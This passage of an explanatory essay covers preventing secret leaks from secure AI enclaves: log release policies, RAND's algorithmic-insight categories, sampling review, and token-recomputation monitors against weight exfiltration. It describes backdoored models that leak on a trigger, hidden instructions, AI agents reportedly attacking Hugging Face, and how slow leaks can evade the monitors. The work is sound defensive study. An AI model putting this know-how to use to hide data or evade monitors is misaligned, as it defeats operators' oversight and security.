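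Few companies could hire even the 320 specialists in the first row, who would have to read all day without a break. Expert review therefore cannot be the general rule for this material, however skilled the reviewers are. The agents' text is also about 75 times the research enclave's cap, so most of it would have to stay inside regardless of its content.

### What a log gives away

Suppose a training job fails and the server writes this line to its log: "Job 881: cannot open /synthetic-maths-first/step-40 with key T7Q4". A rival who read it would learn that the company trains its models on artificial maths problems first, and how far the job got. He would also have a key that may open the company's storage. The programmer who wrote the error message only wanted to help a colleague find the fault.

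Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published a guide to protecting the first kind of secret in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that materially improve an AI system. They sort them into three categories, which logs can reveal in different ways:

| Category | What it covers | Where it might show up in a log or transcript |
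|---|---|---|
| Training | Model designs, methods of cleaning data, rules for how large to make a model | Configuration files, names of datasets, settings printed at the start of a job |
| After training | Cheap techniques that improve a finished model, such as learning from people's ratings | Instructions to raters, scoring rules, examples of rewarded answers |
| Running the model | Ways to make it faster or cheaper, or to get better answers from it | Timings, memory use, hidden instructions that precede a user's question |

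Such ideas can be worth more to a thief than the weights of a single model, because a thief with the computers, data and engineers to use a stolen method could improve every model he trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to steal. Some of the most important ideas could be explained in a phone call, so an egress cap does not protect them.

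The paper's evidence is mostly expert judgement. Twenty specialists, ten of whom attended a workshop in May 2025, rated how feasible each kind of theft was for attackers of different strengths. They worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences. Even a perfect release guard would not stop a researcher from explaining a method in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, are scattered throughout the systems on which companies develop AI. They cite an earlier RAND report's estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to the code-sharing site GitHub contain an unprotected secret. At that rate, about 55 of every 10,000 code changes leaving an enclave would contain one.

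Automated rules can protect credentials much better than they can protect methods. Many keys have a fixed length or a recognisable prefix, so a pattern search can find them, and the owner can cancel any key that gets out. Nobody can write a pattern that picks out the methods that would help a competitor, and the owner can't take a method back once a competitor has it.

### An author nobody has cleared

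Military release procedures depend on the author as well as the reviewer. The engineer who wrote the hull test report was investigated for her clearance. A reviewer can ask her what a figure means, her employer can withdraw her access, and a court can send her to prison. The Pentagon's mail guard of the 1990s left the release decision to the sender. The procedures also assume that a person can read the text and judge what it means.

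An AI model provides none of these assurances. It has no career or freedom to lose, and if a reviewer asks it to explain a sentence, the explanation comes from the same source she is trying to check. Models have also acted outside their instructions, as in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that Reuters reported.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, had already urged companies to treat AI models as a new type of insider threat. In a talk on protecting data centres (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), she warned that such insiders might act with more autonomy than security staff had ever faced. She did not think anyone could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but thought strong containment could buy time.

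A secret can get into a model's text in at least four ways:

- The model repeats it by accident, perhaps by quoting a configuration file in an otherwise useful answer.
- Someone hides instructions in a file or web page, and the model follows them.
- The model leaks it on purpose, because of how it was trained or because somebody tampered with the training.
- An intruder takes over the server and changes the model's words before they leave.

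Security staff at leading AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues they were concerned about tampering with training data. Such tampering could make a model behave normally until a certain phrase or date appeared, then copy secrets to a less protected place. Anthropic has shown that part of this is possible by training a model to write sound code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A company could therefore test such a model for months and see nothing wrong.

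A human reviewer may notice an accidental leak but miss a message hidden in the wording, so the remedies below differ mainly in how much they depend on human review.

### Keeping the logs and releasing a summary

The simplest remedy is to keep the full text inside the enclave and release only an answer to a particular question. Engineers who need the log itself have to go inside to read it.

Nobody needs to write the answer for a routine fault. The owner can give each kind of event a number and have a small program count them, so that the report of the failed training job leaves the enclave as "14:30, storage error, code 17". An engineer can look up code 17 and see that the job could not open a file, but not which file or with which key. This follows the format-whitelist view, and it works as well here as it did for ship positions. It fails for new faults, which have no number yet and are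 the ones engineers most need to discuss.

Prose summaries follow the expert-reader view, with more safeguards as the stakes rise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a data specialist who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. Without controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second of RAND's five security levels, the leader of the recipe's team gives her a summary of how the results vary with the data. At the third, a researcher cleared for the recipe writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel, and monitoring software raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material.

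The fourth level adds two approvers and a unique mark in each copy, so that the company can trace a leak to its recipient. The operating system also tags any document the specialist derives from the summary and restricts where she can send it. At the fifth level, the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, and the specialist does not know who works on the recipe. A security officer reviews the summary, and two people carry it across on a disk.

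These steps take time and reduce trust between colleagues. The specialist cannot check the summary against the recipe, and if the summary leaves out a detail she needs, she has to ask again. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the drawbacks of the strictest measures but disagreed about whether the protection was worth them.

Summaries also protect weights much better than they protect ideas. The SL5 draft recommends shrinking outputs because a page is too small to hold a terabyte of weights. But a page explaining why a training run succeeded may reveal the whole secret, even if a gigabyte of temperature readings would reveal none of it. A summary is therefore safe only if it answers a narrow question, as the data specialist's did, and leaves out the reasons. To check this, the reviewer still has to know which reasons matter.

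A model could read the logs that people cannot, but if it wrote the summaries, an untrusted author would decide their final text. Even an honest model could cause a leak if it had access to more than the person asking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal one team's methods to another in its suggestions. They cite a 2025 discovery that a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial assistant, let attackers extract source code and access keys from private repositories. At their fourth level, staff who work with sensitive methods may not use assistants that run on another company's computers.

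Delaying release can help where summarising does not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years. An owner could keep logs inside the enclave until the methods in them were common knowledge, then release the logs to outside researchers. Before release, staff would have to replace any keys that appear in the logs and decide whether each method had lost its value.

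### Reading a sample

An owner could let more text out and have experts read a random sample of it. Let *s* be the share of files they read and *d* the chance that an expert notices a secret in a file she reads. If *k* files contain secrets, the chance that the experts find at least one is 1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*.

If reviewers read 1% of the files and notice 70% of the secrets in them, they have a 0.7% chance of finding a secret that appears in only one file. If a hundred files contain a secret, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 50%. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against a single leak but a reasonable way to find a recurring fault, such as a program that prints its password every time it starts. Once reviewers find one case, the programmers can correct all the others.

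Even reading a 1% sample of the text from 1,000 agents would take about 1,960 hours a day, or the work of 245 people. The owner could get more from fewer readers by sampling mostly from agents that could read the weights or the training code. A language model could also pick out suspicious passages, although the models tested on the White House sentences missed about a fifth of what they should have caught.

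For a hidden code, *d* is close to zero, so the formula gives a chance close to zero for any number of files. Reading a larger sample would barely change it.

### Releasing by exception

Another approach combines the trusted label with human review by treating everything an agent writes as secret and letting a person approve individual messages. Zhang's Agent libOS, the labelling system described earlier, works this way, and some of its other rules are useful against an untrusted author.

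Labels follow data from one agent to another, so an agent that has read a secret file cannot remove the label by having a helper send the contents. A person's approval also cannot give an agent a permission that the operator never granted. If an agent has no permission to use a network service, it cannot send a message through that service, even if someone is tricked into approving the message.

Zhang also separates secrecy from trustworthiness. A person may agree that a text contains no secrets, but this does not make it safe to act on. The distinction matters most for code, because the receiving side will run it. A program that a model wrote inside an enclave might contain no secrets and still have a flaw like the ones in Anthropic's experiment. Code therefore needs an outbound check for secrets and an inbound check for sabotage, and a reviewer looking for one problem could easily miss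 the other.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how often agents request releases. If 1,000 agents each requested five releases a day and each release took two minutes to check, the company would need about 21 full-time reviewers. That is far fewer than the 24,500 needed to read everything, but the reviewers might soon start approving requests without reading them.

Zhang's design also trusts the person who approves a release and the system's administrators. An administrator with direct access to the database could alter the records that a later investigation would rely on.

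### Recomputing the model's answers

Re-running part of the model's work can expose an intruder on the server without anyone having to understand the text. Normally, the model gives every possible next token a score, and the server picks one using random numbers. The server generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which token it should have picked.

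In one common method, the server adds a random number *g*ᵢ to the score ℓᵢ of each token *i* and picks the token for which ℓᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ is largest. *T* is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The check that Rinberg and colleagues propose uses this as follows:

1. A trusted system logs every question, answer and seed, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. A separate verification server secretly picks a random sample of the logged answers.
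3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each one and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position.
4. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to produce, and security staff investigate.

An honest server will not match perfectly because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same total, this can change which one is chosen. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding made the choice uncertain for only about 2% of tokens.

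That small amount of slack limits how much an intruder can send. As with versions of a file, a choice among *A* acceptable tokens carries at most log₂ *A* bits, and the sum over all positions is the limit for the whole answer. If the check would accept two tokens at 2% of the positions in a 500-token answer and only one everywhere else, the answer could hide at most ten bits. The limit holds for any code the intruder uses, as long as he avoids being flagged.

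Rinberg and colleagues measured this slack on four open-weight models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, an intruder who stayed within the limits could use less than 0.5% of the traffic to carry out weights. At the traffic volume in their example, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Elsewhere they claim, more cautiously, a slowdown of at least 100 times.

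This could make a volume cap workable for a company that serves the public, because the company would be limiting the hidden information in its answers rather than the answers themselves. If an intruder could use only 0.5% of the 20 gigabytes in the earlier example, he would get at most 100 megabytes a day and need nearly seven years to steal a quarter of a terabyte.

Checking a finished answer takes a moderate amount of compute, because it needs only one pass through the model. According to Rinberg and colleagues, this is three to ten times as fast as writing the answer. The sample can also be small. If 1% of 500 million daily messages carried stolen data, checking little more than 0.02% of the traffic would almost certainly find a thousand of those messages. However, the verification server needs its own copy of the weights, so the owner has one more machine to protect. The log of questions,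 answers and seeds also has to stay inside the enclave.

False alarms are a harder problem. Rinberg and colleagues report a false alarm rate below 1% in their abstract, but 0.01% in the body of the paper. If the rate applies to each token, 1% could mean an average of five false flags in every 500-token answer, and 0.01% about one in every twenty answers. They also leave each company to decide how many flags should trigger an investigation.

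Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried to supply that missing rule. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also took part in the earlier study. The three researchers found that, depending on the model, 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one token that did not match. When they applied the earlier flagging method and raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, nearly every honest stream of 250 answers set off the alarm. The earlier study had not prescribed that use, but the result shows that a company could not use its method as an alarm without changing it.

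Their own method gathers evidence over many answers. They first use trusted traffic to estimate how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes. The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by a number above 1 after an answer with a suspicious mismatch, and by a number slightly below 1 after an ordinary answer. They set the multipliers so that the score is not expected to grow if the server is honest. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200.

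An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever causing an alarm, because its average score can't exceed 1, even if each stream that reaches 200 is counted at that moment. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for errors in the initial estimates, which brings the total to 1% however long the monitor runs. A company can therefore check the score after every answer without raising that limit. The guarantee holds only while the questions, the model and the server software stay like those in the trusted traffic, so the company may need to estimate the rates again after an update.

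In simulations on four models, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every stream from an attacker with limited knowledge of the server, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew more and leaked slowly was much harder to catch. On one model the monitor caught every stream that leaked about 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030. The tests therefore did not establish the minimum leak rate the monitor can detect on that model.

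Such rates would make stealing a large model very slow, but they would not protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It is another reason to keep keys in hardware that the server cannot read.

The models in both studies were much smaller than the ones a thief would most want. The method also assumes that intruders cannot send data out another way, such as through the timing of messages, and cannot predict which answers the company will check. A very fast theft could be over before the verification server had examined its sample, so the company would still need to cap total traffic.

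The most important limit of recomputing an answer is that it cannot show whether the model should have written it. If the model quotes a training method or follows hidden instructions, the trusted copy will produce the same words from the same input and the check will pass. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no defence if a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. Answers that a rival collects for distillation would also pass, because the rival wants the model's genuine answers. The method protects against a dishonest server, but an owner who also distrusts the model needs another safeguard.

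### A data centre built only to answer questions

Thiergart's 2025 talk listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models for users under the strictest security level. RAND has since argued that they can, if they accept a much narrower service. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes purpose-built sites that would run finished models and protect them from the most capable states.

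The design divides the site into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A diode can be as simple as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no command from an intruder can reverse the flow. The rules for passing data between the parts are formally verified, meaning engineers have proved mathematically that they meet their specification.

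The machine-rule view applies to the building as well as the guard. A verified protocol could ensure that every answer belongs to one question, stays under a set length and goes back to the person who asked, but not that the answer contains no secret, because nobody can write a specification for that. The diodes have a similar limit. One that points inwards can deliver questions without giving stolen data a way out, but the answers still need an outward link, which can carry a stolen file as easily as an answer.

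The design's restrictions would also reduce how much data leaves the enclave. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as drawbacks, and for that reason recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trial projects instead of general use. Fixed software should produce fewer new faults, so engineers would have less need to send logs out. Limiting the number of users would keep the volume of generated text down. If 1,000 analysts each asked 100 questions a day and received one-page answers of two kilobytes, the site would send out 200 megabytes a day. That is just under the cap worked out earlier, so the owner could enforce a physical limit that would be too low for a public service.

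The company would also know who its users were, and could require them to hold clearances and work on protected networks. This would make distillation harder and give investigators someone to question after a leak. But if the model can answer an analyst freely, its answers can still contain information she should not have.

RAND believes companies could build such sites now with proven technology. It also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so the case for the complete system still rests on engineering arguments rather than experience with one in use. A company that adopted it would have to run its public service elsewhere, with another copy of the weights to offer the same model.
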